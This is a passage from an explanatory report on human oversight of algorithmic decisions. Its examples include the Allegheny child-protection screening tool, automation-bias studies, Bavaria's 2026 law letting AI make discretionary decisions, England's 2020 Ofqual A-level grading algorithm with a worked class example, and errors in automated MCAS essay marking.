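| 15-year-old | "What happens if the doctor disagrees with the program?" | "They have to do what the program said" |
| 7-year-old | "The computer put a mark on Teddy's picture. Is Teddy definitely ill?" | "Yes, because the computer knows" |

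If many parents give the same wrong answer, the hospital should rewrite the explanation. A parent who answers correctly may only be repeating what the doctor said, so it also helps to watch what people do. *Do You Trust It... or Check It?* (2026) describes an experiment with 12 children aged 8 to 10. An AI helper gives them suggestions that are deliberately only partly correct, and the researchers observe whether the children check and correct them. They then ask the children why they believed or doubted the helper. Afterwards, they explain that AI can be wrong and that checking it is reasonable, so that no child goes home believing the mistakes. Twelve children are too few to show how understanding changes with age, but a hospital could use the same method with an invented patient.

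## When do human reviewers correct a system, and when do they follow it?

Reviewers are most likely to correct software when they have relevant information that it lacks, along with the time and authority to act on it. When they see only what the software has already analysed, or expect blame for disagreeing, they often follow it even when it is wrong. Some of the best evidence comes from US child-protection hotlines, where researchers have studied real decisions by experienced staff.

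### How the Allegheny tool works

When someone reports a concern about a child in Allegheny County, the call screener writes down the allegation and identifies the people in the household. The screening tool then searches for those people in the county's data warehouse, without using what the caller said. The warehouse links child-protection files with records from the jail, juvenile probation, public benefits, and mental health and addiction services.

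A statistical model estimates each child's chance of entering foster care within two years if the county investigates. The tool turns this estimate into a score from 1 to 20 by comparing it with past reports, so a 20 puts the child among the 5% at highest risk. The score is a ranking and doesn't show how likely placement is. The screener sees the highest score of any child in the household, so if three siblings score 6, 9 and 19, the report counts as a 19.

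In the tool's first version, a foster-care score of 18 or more triggered the auto screen-in default, and a screener needed a supervisor's approval to close the report. The county replaced the model in 2018 and revised the rules for the default, but screeners were still using the tool when the county published its 2024 evaluation. The county uses the score only for the screening decision and doesn't pass it to the caseworkers who visit the family.

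### When screeners saw the wrong score

For part of the tool's early use, a technical fault fed wrong values into the model, so some scores were too high or too low, and the screeners didn't know. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova used the fault as a natural experiment. They recalculated the score each screener should have seen and checked whether screeners treated wrong scores differently from correct ones.

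The screeners' decisions changed after the county introduced the tool, which shows that they paid attention to it. But they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even if overriding it required a supervisor's approval, so they were not just rejecting scores at random.

Screeners can partly tell correct scores from mistaken ones and still miss most of the errors. Suppose they investigate 75 of 100 families with a correct high score and 60 of 100 families whose high score is a mistake. Those 60 families get an investigation that the correct score would not have recommended.

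Screeners were also well placed to notice the errors this fault produced. They could look up many of the same records, so a score of 19 might have seemed odd for a family whose records showed little cause for concern. Errors are harder to notice when a model has learned a misleading pattern, because every record it uses may be accurate. The "correct" score in this study is the one the model would have given without the fault, which may itself have been a poor guide to the child's safety.

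### Racial disparities and the county's defence

*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), by Hao-Fei Cheng, Logan Stapleton and colleagues, draws on interviews with Allegheny screeners and compares four years of screening decisions with what would have happened if the score alone had determined whom to investigate. With the score alone, the investigation rate would have been 20 percentage points higher for Black children than for white children. The gap in the screeners' actual decisions was nine points.

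Screeners said they considered the whole situation, including the allegation, and adjusted for what they saw as the tool's weaknesses. But the study doesn't show that the racial gap was smaller than it would have been without the tool, since it compared the screeners only with a fully automated system that the county never used. A smaller gap also doesn't prove that the decisions were better, because screeners could narrow it by closing reports about Black children who were in danger as well as by sparing families an unnecessary visit.

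The study's results on accuracy were more mixed, and accuracy is hard to measure here. If nobody investigates a report, the child is much less likely to enter foster care, whatever is happening at home. Researchers therefore can't assume that closing a report was correct just because the child wasn't placed in foster care.

Critics object to the records as well as the racial gap. The political scientist Virginia Eubanks argued in *Automating Inequality* (2018) that the tool confuses poverty with poor parenting because its data comes mostly from public services. A mother who gets treatment for depression through a public programme leaves a record in the county's data, while one who pays a private therapist may not. In 2023, the American Civil Liberties Union and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group criticised the tool for using records that parents can never escape, such as an old stay in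 jail. That year, the Associated Press reported that the US Justice Department was examining concerns about discrimination against disabled parents. Oregon, which had built a hotline tool inspired by Allegheny's, stopped using it in 2022.

When the Associated Press asked Allegheny County about the racial gap in the tool's scores, officials called the research hypothetical because, they said, staff make the decisions and can always overrule the tool. The county also points to its 2019 evaluation, which found that the tool made screeners somewhat better at identifying children who needed further help and that racial disparities in case openings fell. Katherine Rittenhouse and two of the tool's designers later found that disparities in removals from home narrowed too.

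Cheng and colleagues' results support the county's first reply, since screeners did overrule the tool and the gap shrank. But this also means the system's fairness depends on screeners continuing to overrule the tool. If the county cut staff or discouraged overrides, the gap could widen even if the model stayed the same.

### A randomised trial in Colorado

The Allegheny studies can't fully separate the effect of the tool from other changes at the hotline. The economists Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills avoided this problem in *The Impact of Algorithmic Tools on Child Protection* (2022). They studied a Colorado county where teams meet to discuss which reports to investigate, and randomly chose which reports came with a risk score.

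Children whose reports came with a score went on to have about a third fewer hospital visits for injuries than those whose reports didn't. Racial disparities in contact with child protection also narrowed. The teams did not simply follow the score. Their notes suggest that, with the score summarising the family's history, they paid more attention to the details of the allegation. Software may therefore improve decisions even when people don't adopt its conclusions, and a hotline that judged the tool by how often staff agreed with it could miss the benefit.

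The trial is the strongest evidence that a score can help children, but the size of the benefit is uncertain because serious injuries are rare. A fall from 15 to 10 in every 1,000 children, for example, would be a reduction of a third but a difference of only five children. Hospital visits also include accidents and miss most neglect. The same teams handled reports with and without scores, so what they learned from one group may have influenced how they handled the other. The results may not apply in a county where a high score makes investigation the default.

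### Professionals who followed wrong advice

Radiologists did much worse in a 2023 study by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, which the EDPS cites. In the study, 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from AI. The least experienced were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and about 20% when it was wrong. Experience helped, but the accuracy of the most experienced radiologists still fell from 82% to 46% when the suggestion was wrong.

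In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether people can stop software from discriminating. It asked 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either a discriminatory system or one designed to be fair. They were as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one, and their oversight didn't prevent discrimination. With the fair system, their choices were less biased by gender but still reflected their own prejudices. In interviews, participants said they put their company's interests before fairness. The researchers concluded that staff need guidance on when to override a recommendation.

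These results probably differ from Allegheny's largely because Allegheny's screeners had information that the model didn't use: they had heard the caller describe what happened. A radiologist looks at the same image that the software supposedly analysed, and an immigration officer looks at the same face as age-estimation software. Discrimination is even harder to spot, because each rejected applicant may have some plausible weakness and the pattern appears only across many decisions.

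But the studies also measured different things. Dratsch and colleagues measured how much radiologists' accuracy fell when the advice was wrong, while De-Arteaga and colleagues compared how often screeners followed right and wrong scores. The screeners might look less impressive if they were judged by their loss of accuracy. The radiologists were also reading test images, with no patients waiting for the results.

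Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed more than 100 experiments and found that people and AI together did significantly worse on average than the better of the two alone, a result that Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) stress in *Humanwashing*. The losses were in tasks that involved making decisions, while there were gains in tasks that involved creating something. Combining people and AI also tended to improve results when people were better than the software at the task, and to worsen them when the software was better.

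Wilson and colleagues' suggestion that better models may therefore lead to worse outcomes doesn't follow. If a doctor working alone is right 70% of the time, a model 90%, and the two together 85%, the doctor has made the model's results worse, but patients are still much better off than with the doctor alone. Vaccaro and colleagues found that people with AI generally outperformed people without it, but their review undermines the assumption that adding a reviewer to a good model always makes it safer.

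### Why reviewers go along

Automation bias can lead to two kinds of mistake. A reviewer may act on a wrong output, as when a screener orders an investigation because of a mistakenly high score of 19. She may also fail to act because the software raised no alarm, as when a low score leads her to dismiss a worrying call. An organisation that checks only flagged cases will miss the second kind.

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010) that people monitor automated systems poorly when they have several tasks to do at once, and that this is true of both experts and novices. Practice alone doesn't solve the problem. If software is right nearly every time, a busy person can stop checking it without consequence on most days, and the habit does harm only when the software makes an error.

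The EDPS notes that reviewers may also hesitate to override a recommendation in case it later proves correct. In child protection, a screener who closes a report with a score of 19 could be named in the newspapers if the child is killed. If she follows the score and an innocent family is investigated, few people outside the family will hear of it. Needing a supervisor's approval to override the score adds to this pressure, because she has to argue for an override, while following the score takes no extra effort.

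Accountability can also make people more careful. In laboratory experiments using simulated flight tasks, Linda Skitka and colleagues (2000) found that people who were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of automation bias. A manager who asks staff to justify only their overrides gives them a reason to follow the software. Asking them to justify a sample of all their decisions, including those that agree with the software, would be fairer.

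Many reviewers don't feel entitled to disagree. According to the EDPS, they may feel unqualified to challenge software that handles complex data. Police officers in Durham, England, had the final say over a tool that predicted reoffending, but they frequently followed it. Anna Kawakami and colleagues interviewed Allegheny staff for *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022) and found that organisational pressure, knowledge of the family and beliefs about what the tool could do all affected how much staff relied on the score. Some staff who corrected the tool also felt pressure to agree with it.

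Reviewers can also share the software's errors. AlgoSoc's *Designing a ‘fair’ human-in-the-loop* (2025) describes a workshop on two systems used in healthcare and welfare. Participants observed that both systems seemed to build on the biased intuitions of the staff who were supposed to check them, though the workshop did not measure this. If screeners had long been too suspicious of young mothers, a model trained on their decisions would give young mothers high scores, and the screeners would find those scores convincing.

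### Can a human reviewer make a bad system look acceptable?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examines 41 such policies and argues that they often do more harm than good. The evidence suggests that people can't do what the policies expect of them, such as noticing errors and correcting bias. He also argues that the promise of a reviewer makes it easier for an agency to adopt software that the public would otherwise reject, and lets the agency blame the reviewer when something goes wrong.

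The policies let agencies "shirk accountability for any harms that result", according to a source quoted by Wilson and colleagues. The reviewer takes the blame for a system they had little power to control. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

Part of the trouble is that organisations want reviewers for different reasons. AlgoSoc lists eight roles that the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price identified. Reviewers may be there to correct errors, limit the damage from bad outcomes, give reasons, treat people with dignity, slow the process down, take responsibility, signal that the organisation has followed the rules, or preserve jobs. A person can fill the last three roles without ever catching a mistake. An official who phones a family to explain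 a decision may treat them with dignity, but that doesn't help if the decision is wrong and she can't change it.

Green proposes that before an agency uses an algorithm, it should have to show that the algorithm is appropriate for the decision and provide evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then review this justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

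The Allegheny studies weaken Green's first step, because they show that trained staff can catch some errors under favourable conditions. But they also support his remedy, because families had to rely for years on a safeguard that nobody had properly tested. De-Arteaga and colleagues published their results about four years after the county introduced the tool, and they could test the screeners only because of an accident.

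Green's approach could also delay useful software while leaving poor human decisions in place. The Colorado trial suggests that such a delay may harm children, as some might have avoided injuries if the county had used scores for every report. A small randomised trial before wider use would provide much of the evidence Green demands without delaying all use until the evidence is complete.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

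Sarah Sterz and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that a person can oversee a system effectively only if she has enough power to change its effects, access to the relevant facts, control over her own actions, and intentions that suit the role. Whether she meets these conditions depends on the software's design and the workplace as well as on her.

Allegheny's screeners partly meet the first condition, because they can stop an investigation but may need a supervisor to agree. They also have many of the relevant facts, including the call and the family's records. But they don't know exactly how the model combined those records, and they may never learn what happened to a child after they closed a report. Without that feedback, they can't easily tell when their own judgement is better than the score.

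A screener at the end of a double shift may lack control over her own actions because she is too tired to question anything. The last condition, which concerns the reviewer's intentions, matters because a reviewer can have all the power and information she needs and still protect herself instead of the child. A company recruiter who puts the firm's interests before fairness, as in the Joint Research Centre's interviews, also fails this condition.

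A reviewer needs all four, so an organisation can't make up for a lack of one by adding more of another. Training a teacher to recognise wrong risk scores achieves little if only the head teacher can change them, and giving the teacher that power won't help if she has only 10 seconds for each pupil. *Humans in the loop* (Wagner, Kuebler and Zalnieriute, 2025) raises similar questions, including which options a reviewer has, what data she sees, how much time she gets and how far she is liable for the result.

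### Bavaria's law on decisions by AI

All of these arguments depend on there being a human reviewer. On 2 December 2026, the parliament of the German state of Bavaria passed a law intended to let AI make discretionary decisions, in which an authority may choose between several lawful options. Until now, an official has had to make these decisions, according to Antenne Bayern's *Was darf KI?*. The Bayerische Staatszeitung, a weekly newspaper, reports that the governing CSU and Free Voters voted for the law, while the Greens, the SPD and the AfD opposed it.

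The bill that the Bavarian government introduced in July, published as the Bayerischer Landtag's *Fünftes Modernisierungsgesetz Bayern* (2026), is worded very broadly. It permits authorities to use AI and to run procedures fully automatically, "subject to other rules". Automatic systems may also issue an administrative decision entirely by themselves. These clauses mention neither discretion nor children. Germany's federal law on administrative procedure, by contrast, excludes discretionary decisions from full automation. In May, Deutschlandfunk's *Pflicht für beglaubigte Kopien abgeschafft* (2026) reported that Florian Herrmann, the head of the Bavarian state chancellery, had said the draft would let AI take discretionary decisions.

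Herrmann also brought up child protection when he presented the bill to parliament in the summer, according to a report by the broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk that BNT published in Bulgarian. He argued that people making discretionary decisions are often already estimating probabilities, such as whether someone will reoffend or whether a child is in danger, and that AI could help. He added that the technology would have to document the criteria behind each decision and that people could still go to court. He also said that human judgement isn't infallible and that AI might make decisions faster and perhaps even more fairly.

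Mario Martini, a law professor at the University of the Bundeswehr in Munich, replied that the law requires officials to make a value judgement and balance conflicting interests, not just calculate probabilities. He thinks AI can't yet make that judgement or balance those interests. An algorithm can find patterns in similar past cases, but it can't account for all the consequences for the people in a particular case.

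Detlef Rüsch, who works in child protection at the youth office in Freising, described visiting a family and thinking the office should remove the child. His colleague disagreed because the bond between the parents and child was so strong. The head of department sided with her, the child stayed, and Rüsch now believes this was right. He said that two or three professionals always make such decisions together, and that handing them to AI would inevitably lead to mistakes.

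Herrmann is right that judging danger involves estimating probabilities, and the Colorado trial suggests that software can help estimate them. But two social workers could agree that a child has a 20% chance of serious harm and still disagree about whether to break up the family. Rüsch and his colleague seem to have disagreed partly over how much weight to give the child's bond with the parents. More accurate predictions can't settle that question, although somebody would have to settle it in advance by choosing a risk threshold.

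Rüsch's story is one case, and he chose one that ended well. Colleagues can also share the same prejudices or defer to a senior member of the team. Still, Rüsch's colleague had met the family and was willing to contradict him, and Allegheny's screeners are useful for much the same reason. Running the same model twice would not provide that kind of second opinion.

Documenting the criteria is also harder for a language model than for a simple points system. An authority can print the points system's full calculation, but the reasons a language model writes for its output may not describe what produced it. German courts reviewing a discretionary decision mainly check whether the authority considered the right factors and stayed within the law, and they don't usually substitute their own choice. If the documented reasons aren't the real ones, the court may not be reviewing how the decision was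 actually made.

The law probably won't allow AI to remove children on its own. What it permits is subject to other rules, and federal law requires youth offices to have several professionals assess a suspected danger to a child together. If parents oppose a removal, the office must involve a family court. Herrmann has named grants, public procurement, the approval of markets and simple building permits as the most sensible first uses, and the government hasn't decided exactly where or when authorities will use AI. In child protection, authorities are more likely to show professionals a risk score before they decide, as in Allegheny County. The evidence from hotlines would then be directly relevant, as would the risk that a team gradually stops questioning the score.

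The opposition mainly complains that the law itself sets no such limits. Johannes Becher of the Greens called the law a "blank cheque" for AI. He accepts automation for standard procedures but wants people to decide cases that call for experience and sensitivity. The Greens and the SPD had proposed amendments to reserve discretionary decisions for people. Markus Saller of the Free Voters replied that one could define and regulate such things to death.

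Going to court may also be a poor substitute for a human decision. Abendzeitung's *Richter KI* explains that Bavaria has largely abolished the procedure for asking an authority to reconsider a decision, so most people who disagree with an automated one would have to sue. Horst Arnold of the SPD predicts a flood of lawsuits. A group of lawyers within the CSU, which leads the government, has suggested restoring the procedure for automated decisions so that a person would review the case before it reached a court. Existing law offers some protection, because authorities can't enforce a fully automated decision immediately unless a statute specifically allows it.

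## Why did England's 2020 exam grades fail?

England's 2020 grades failed mainly because they depended heavily on how a school's earlier pupils had done, and nobody who knew a pupil's work could correct a wrong grade before the pupil received it. The algorithm worked as designed and came close to meeting the government's request for national results similar to those of other years.

The government cancelled exams in March 2020 because of the coronavirus pandemic. Schools then sent the exam boards their judgements of the grade each pupil would most likely have achieved in each subject and the pupil's rank among everyone taking that subject at the school. Ofqual's algorithm used these judgements and other data to set the final grades. Ofqual's 319-page technical report, *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020), describes the method.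 This section focuses on A levels, the exams that pupils take at about 18 and that universities use for admissions.

### From a school's past results to a pupil's grade

For each subject at each school, the algorithm first predicted what share of pupils would get each grade. It started with the school's results from the previous three years, then adjusted them if this year's pupils had done better or worse than their predecessors in their GCSEs, the exams taken at about 16:

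Pₖ = cₖ + r × (qₖ − pₖ)

- k is a grade, such as B.
- Pₖ is the predicted share of this year's pupils who get grade k or higher.
- cₖ is the share of the school's pupils who got grade k or higher in the previous three years.
- qₖ is the share of this year's pupils who would get grade k or higher if they did as well as pupils across the country with similar GCSE results.
- pₖ is the same calculation for the school's past pupils.
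- r is the share of pupils whose GCSE results were available. Ofqual worked this out separately for past and present pupils and used the lower figure.

The difference between qₖ and pₖ shows how much stronger or weaker the 2020 group is. To calculate qₖ and pₖ, Ofqual sorted pupils into ten bands by average GCSE score. In the subject it used as an example, 78.6% of pupils in the top band had achieved at least an A, compared with 23.0% in the third band. If nobody's GCSE results were available, r would be zero and the prediction would repeat the school's past results.

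The school's ranking then determined which pupils got which grades. Finally, Ofqual adjusted grade boundaries across the country to bring each subject's results close to a national target.

### One class of 20

Suppose 60 pupils at a school took a subject over the previous three years and none got an A* or an A. This year 20 pupils are taking it. GCSE results are available for 57 of the 60 past pupils (95%) and 18 of the 20 current pupils (90%), so r is 0.9.

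| Grade or higher | Past results (c) | Expected for past pupils (p) | Expected for this year's pupils (q) | Prediction (P) | Pupils out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A* | 0% | 1% | 1% | 0.0% | 0 |
| A | 0% | 8% | 10% | 1.8% | 0 |
| B | 20% | 27% | 33% | 25.4% | 5 |
| C | 60% | 58% | 64% | 65.4% | 13 |
| D | 85% | 86% | 90% | 88.6% | 18 |
| E | 95% | 97% | 98% | 95.9% | 19 |

The share of pupils with a B or higher is 20 + 0.9 × (33 − 27) = 25.4%, or 5.08 pupils, which rounds to five. The 20th pupil gets a U, which is a fail. If the national adjustment changes nothing, the grades are as follows.

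| Rank in class | Teacher's grade | Final grade |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A* | B |
| 2 | A | B |
| 3–5 | B | B |
| 6–7 | B | C |
| 8–13 | C | C |
| 14–15 | C | D |
| 16–18 | D | D |
| 19 | D | E |
| 20 | E | U |

The best pupil drops two grades because the formula predicts only about a third of a pupil with an A, which rounds to zero. Her teacher's A* has no effect because, in a class of this size, the algorithm uses the teacher's ranking of the pupils but not the predicted grades. The results would be the same if the teacher had predicted an A* for all 20 pupils.

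Her GCSE results count only as part of the group's results. If they put her in the third band and she later became an outstanding student, the calculation would not reflect it. If they had put her in the top band, the prediction for an A would have risen to 4.6%, or 0.9 of a pupil, and she would have got an A, but she still could not have got an A*.

Ofqual was warned of this problem before the results came out. Schools Week's *John Dickens – email search results* (2021), correspondence released after a freedom of information request, includes the warning that students would be "judged on their schools' prior attainment and not on individual merit", and that the method would penalise improving schools.

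### Why small classes gained

A school's past results are a poor guide if few pupils have taken the subject. Ofqual therefore measured the size of each group by the harmonic mean, 2 ÷ (1/n + 1/h), where n is the number of pupils in 2020 and h is the total for the previous years. If the mean was below 5, pupils received their teachers' grades. If it was above 15, the algorithm did not use those grades, and from 5 to 15 it combined them with the school's past results.

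The class of 20 scores 2 ÷ (1/20 + 1/60) = 30, so its teachers' grades have no weight. A German class with three pupils this year and nine in the past scores 4.5 and keeps its teachers' grades. If it had six pupils this year and 18 in the past, it would score 9, and its teachers' grades would have a weight of 60%.

Teachers' grades were generous on the whole, so letting small classes keep them helped subjects with many such classes. In music, 69% of schools and colleges had groups small enough to keep their teachers' grades, and the share of pupils with at least an A was 17.5 percentage points above Ofqual's national prediction. In psychology, only 8% had groups that small, and the share was half a percentage point above the prediction.

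The effect is clear among pupils who took both mathematics and further mathematics, because further mathematics is harder but usually has smaller classes. The share of these pupils who did at least as well in further mathematics as in mathematics rose from 26.7% in 2019 to 42.6% in 2020.

Ofqual considered offsetting these gains by lowering grades in larger classes, but decided this would punish pupils for generous grading elsewhere. Pupils in larger classes still had to compete for university places with the pupils who had gained.

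### Who lost grades

The algorithm lowered 39.1% of the 718,276 A-level grades that teachers had submitted, left 58.7% unchanged and raised 2.2%. Most of the reductions were by a single grade, and Ofqual stressed that 96.4% of final grades were within one grade of the teacher's. But most A-level pupils take three subjects, and small reductions add up. Ofqual's later study *Grading gaps in summer 2020* estimated the chance of a three-grade gap for various kinds of pupil, including 14.5% for one male candidate and 17% for an Asian female candidate. These gaps must be totals across several subjects, because only about one grade in 500 fell by three or more.

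The share of private school grades that were A or A* rose from 43.9% in 2019 to 48.6%. That is 4.7 points, compared with 2.0 at comprehensive schools and 0.3 at sixth-form and further education colleges. Small classes probably explain part of the difference. But private schools started from a much higher level, and proportionally their top grades rose by 11%, hardly more than the 10% at comprehensives. The colleges have a stronger complaint, since their top grades rose by only about 1%. Many of them teach large groups, which didn't benefit from the exception for small classes.

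The dispute about poorer pupils is over what to compare their grades with. According to Schools Week's *A level results 2020* (2020), the algorithm cut the share of grades at C or above from what teachers had submitted by 10.42 percentage points for the poorest third of pupils and 8.34 for the best-off third. Ofqual instead compared the final grades with those from previous years. Adding the cuts back to Ofqual's 2020 figures gives a rough estimate of the shares teachers had submitted.

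| Grades at C or above | Poorest third | Best-off third | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 exams | 72.6% | 80.3% | 7.7 points |
| Teachers' grades, 2020 | 85.0% | 89.3% | 4.3 points |
| Algorithm's grades, 2020 | 74.6% | 81.0% | 6.4 points |

Poorer pupils therefore lost more than others compared with their teachers' grades, but the gap in final results between the two groups was smaller than in 2019. Ofqual replied that teachers tend to overestimate disadvantaged pupils more, and that they have less room to be generous to better-off pupils because more of them already do well. Ofqual's *Annex Q* (2020) adds that at A and A* the cuts were larger for better-off pupils. Critics could answer that exams put poorer pupils at a disadvantage and that teachers had partly corrected for it. This can't be settled from the figures, because nobody knows how the pupils would have done in the exams.

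Ofqual also found that, among pupils with strong GCSE results, the share of A grades had risen slightly whatever the pupils' background. This is some evidence against the claim that the algorithm held back bright, poor pupils as a group. But Ofqual classified pupils by how deprived their neighbourhood was, and the pupil in the invented class lost her A* because of her school's record. An average that included pupils from similar neighbourhoods at more successful schools could hide her loss.

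### Ofqual's defence

If Ofqual had accepted the teachers' grades, the share of A* grades would have risen from 7.7% to 13.9% in one year, and the share at A or above from 25.2% to 37.7%. Between 2018 and 2019, the share at A or above had changed by about one percentage point. Universities and employers would have found it hard to compare pupils from different years.

Teachers could predict too many high grades without being dishonest. Suppose ten pupils each have a 70% chance of a B and a 30% chance of a C. A teacher who gives each of them the most likely grade will predict ten Bs, although only about seven would get one. In interviews with more than 50 school staff, Ofqual found that nearly all had predicted what pupils should be able to achieve, without allowing for those who have a bad day.

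Schools also reached their grades in different ways. Some started from their past results, while others asked teachers for predictions first and adjusted them later or not at all. Accepting every grade would have rewarded pupils whose schools graded generously, and Ofqual said its main purpose was to prevent this unfairness. It asked schools to rank pupils because research suggests teachers are better at comparing pupils than at predicting their grades.

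Ofqual tested several methods on results from 2019. In 51 of 55 A-level subjects, its chosen method came within one grade of the real result for more than 90% of pupils, not counting schools with fewer than 10 pupils in the subject. Ofqual told schools in its *Letter to heads of centre* (2020) that the method would give "the fairest and most accurate results possible".

The accuracy test was easier than the real task because it assumed that schools had ranked their pupils correctly. It also counted a result one grade too low as accurate, though a pupil could lose a university place because of it. Ofqual pointed out that in ordinary marking, too, examiners often disagree with a senior examiner about which grade a pupil deserves. But pupils who doubt an ordinary mark can ask someone to look at their exam paper again, which pupils in 2020 could not do because there was no exam paper.

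### The withdrawal

Pupils received their A-level grades on 13 August, and on 17 August Ofqual told the exam boards to give each pupil the higher of the teacher's grade and the algorithm's. The same rule applied to GCSE results, which were due that week. The algorithm had largely done what Ofqual designed it to do, though the prime minister later called it a "mutant algorithm", as *Teaching Resources for Embedding Ethics in Mathematics* (2023) recounts.

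Ofqual's later research, reported in Schools Week's *Exams 2020*, found that the algorithm's grades would have matched the usual relationship between pupils' backgrounds and results more closely than the grades that replaced them. This is weak evidence that the algorithm gave individual pupils the right grades, because Ofqual had built it to reproduce past patterns. According to *Grading gaps in summer 2020*, it isn't possible to know whether the teacher's grade or the algorithm's was more accurate.

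The replacement grades were also unfair for some pupils. Tes' *GCSEs* (2020) reports that about 6,300 GCSE entries from pupils with weak earlier results, most of them at private schools, may have received grades that were far too generous. The same was true of the algorithm's grades, so keeping the algorithm wouldn't have solved this problem.

### A published method, but no reasons for a pupil

Ofqual chose the method partly because it was easier to explain than the alternatives. Schools knew in advance that it would draw on their past results, but according to Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020), the detailed explanation came out only on 13 August, the day pupils received their grades. Earlier publication would have given outsiders time to find the problem with exceptional pupils at weaker schools.

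It wouldn't have given those pupils a better reason for their grades. An honest explanation to the best pupil in the invented class would be: "Your school ranked you first out of 20, but nobody there has got an A in this subject for three years." That fully explains her grade without mentioning her work. A counterfactual explanation would be no more useful to her. She was already first, so she could have got a higher grade only if earlier pupils had got better results or she and her classmates had done better in their GCSEs.

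*Fuck the Algorithm* (2025), a paper on algorithmic bias named after a chant at the protests, considers it reasonable to correct a school's grades if its teachers have usually been too generous. But it argues that making grades follow the school's past results so closely is an unfair way to measure an individual's achievement. This distinction lets a reader accept Ofqual's point about generous teachers and still object to what happened to the pupil ranked first.

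### Nobody could correct the grade

Teachers contributed a great deal of judgement, but only before the grades were calculated. They knew enough to recognise a wrong grade but couldn't change it. Some didn't even control the information they had supplied. In Ofqual's interviews, a number of class teachers said they never saw the final grades or ranking after senior staff had combined the classes.

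Ofqual could have shown schools the provisional grades and asked for evidence about the largest reductions. The algorithm lowered about 3.5% of A-level grades, roughly 25,000, by two or more grades. Examiners could have looked at these pupils' mock exams and coursework, although schools had kept different kinds of work and results day was only about two months after they submitted their grades. Many of the reductions would probably have stood, because some schools had predicted results far better than any they had achieved before. But if the algorithm had lowered a pupil's grade from her teacher's A* to a B, a review would have given her some chance of a correction.

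The outside experts on Ofqual's advisory group had no power to change the grading method. The Royal Statistical Society had offered two statisticians to help but objected to the confidentiality terms Ofqual wanted them to accept.

The grounds for appeal were also narrow. Pupils couldn't challenge their teacher's grade or their place in the ranking. Their school could appeal if it had submitted the wrong information or the exam board had used the information incorrectly. Shortly before results day, Ofqual also allowed schools to argue that their past results were a poor guide, for example after a major change in leadership. None of these grounds allowed an appeal arguing that a pupil's own work deserved a higher grade.

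### When software marks the essay itself

Automated essay marking has a great advantage over Ofqual's algorithm because it assesses the pupil's own work. The software typically learns from essays that people have scored and then scores new ones. If a score is wrong, a teacher can read the essay and explain why.

Software gave incorrect scores to about 1,400 of 750,000 essays in Massachusetts's school tests, known as MCAS, according to a summary of Boston.com's *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap*. The state sends schools preliminary results and gives them time to report anything that looks wrong. A teacher in the city of Lowell did so in mid-July 2025, which is how the fault came to light. Wendy Crocker-Roberge, an assistant superintendent there, re-marked three essays and told Boston.com that two were off by one or two points. The third had received zero out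 of seven, and she gave it six. The testing contractor, Cognia, then rescored the affected essays and checked random batches of others.

Random checks alone might easily have missed the fault. It affected only about one essay in 540, so a reviewer who read 500 at random would have had a roughly 40% chance of finding no affected essays. The teacher had reason to doubt particular scores because she knew what her pupils could do. But teachers are less likely to question a score that is one point too low, and they may not report one that is too high, so their checks probably catch mainly large errors that harm pupils.

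Accounts of the cause differ. The summary of the Boston.com article attributes the problem to a temporary technical issue. ClassCloud, an education newsletter and a weaker source than the news report, says that Crocker-Roberge reviewed nearly 1,000 essays and found that the software had taken points off for poor reasons, such as quoting the passage without quotation marks. If that is right, the software had a bad marking rule as well as a temporary fault, and rescoring with the same rule wouldn't fix the scores.

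Regulators disagree about how much marking to leave to software. In New Jersey, machines alone scored about 90% of the essays in the main state tests in one recent year, according to an education department spokesperson quoted by ClassCloud. In England, Ofqual (2026) said in January that using AI as the only marker breaks its rules, which require human judgement. Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners' work* explains that the rules define an assessor as a person. Ofqual considers AI promising for training examiners and checking their work, but "nowhere near ready" to take over marking in important exams.

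Ofqual's chief regulator, Sir Ian Bauckham, gave MPs two objections to AI marking that recall the problems of 2020. According to Sky News' *'Cause for anxiety' over AI being used by students to cheat* (2026), he said that pupils taking important exams should be able to ask why they received a mark, and that appeals would be complex and difficult to run if AI had been the main marker. In an article for Tes, Bauckham also argued that pupils legitimately expect trained examiners to mark their work.

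Better software could weaken the argument about readiness, but not necessarily the argument about reasons, because the reasons a language model gives for a mark may not reflect how it produced the mark. An appeal, however, may only need a second examiner who can read the essay and mark it independently.

Ofqual's rule doesn't guarantee that independence. An examiner who sees the software's mark first may follow it, as radiologists followed wrong suggestions about mammograms. It would be safer if the examiner marked the essay first and the software checked the mark afterwards. If the two marks were far apart, a second examiner could read the essay without seeing either.

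## Do risk scores and alerts about pupils help them?

Schools use dropout scores to decide which pupils to help, but the evidence that this benefits pupils is mixed. In Wisconsin, the scores ranked pupils fairly well, but researchers couldn't tell whether more pupils graduated as a result. A trial of a simpler warning system in other states found fewer absences and failed courses within a year. Much less is known about alerts that call for an immediate response, such as a warning that a pupil has a gun, and many of these alerts are false.

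### What Wisconsin's schools saw

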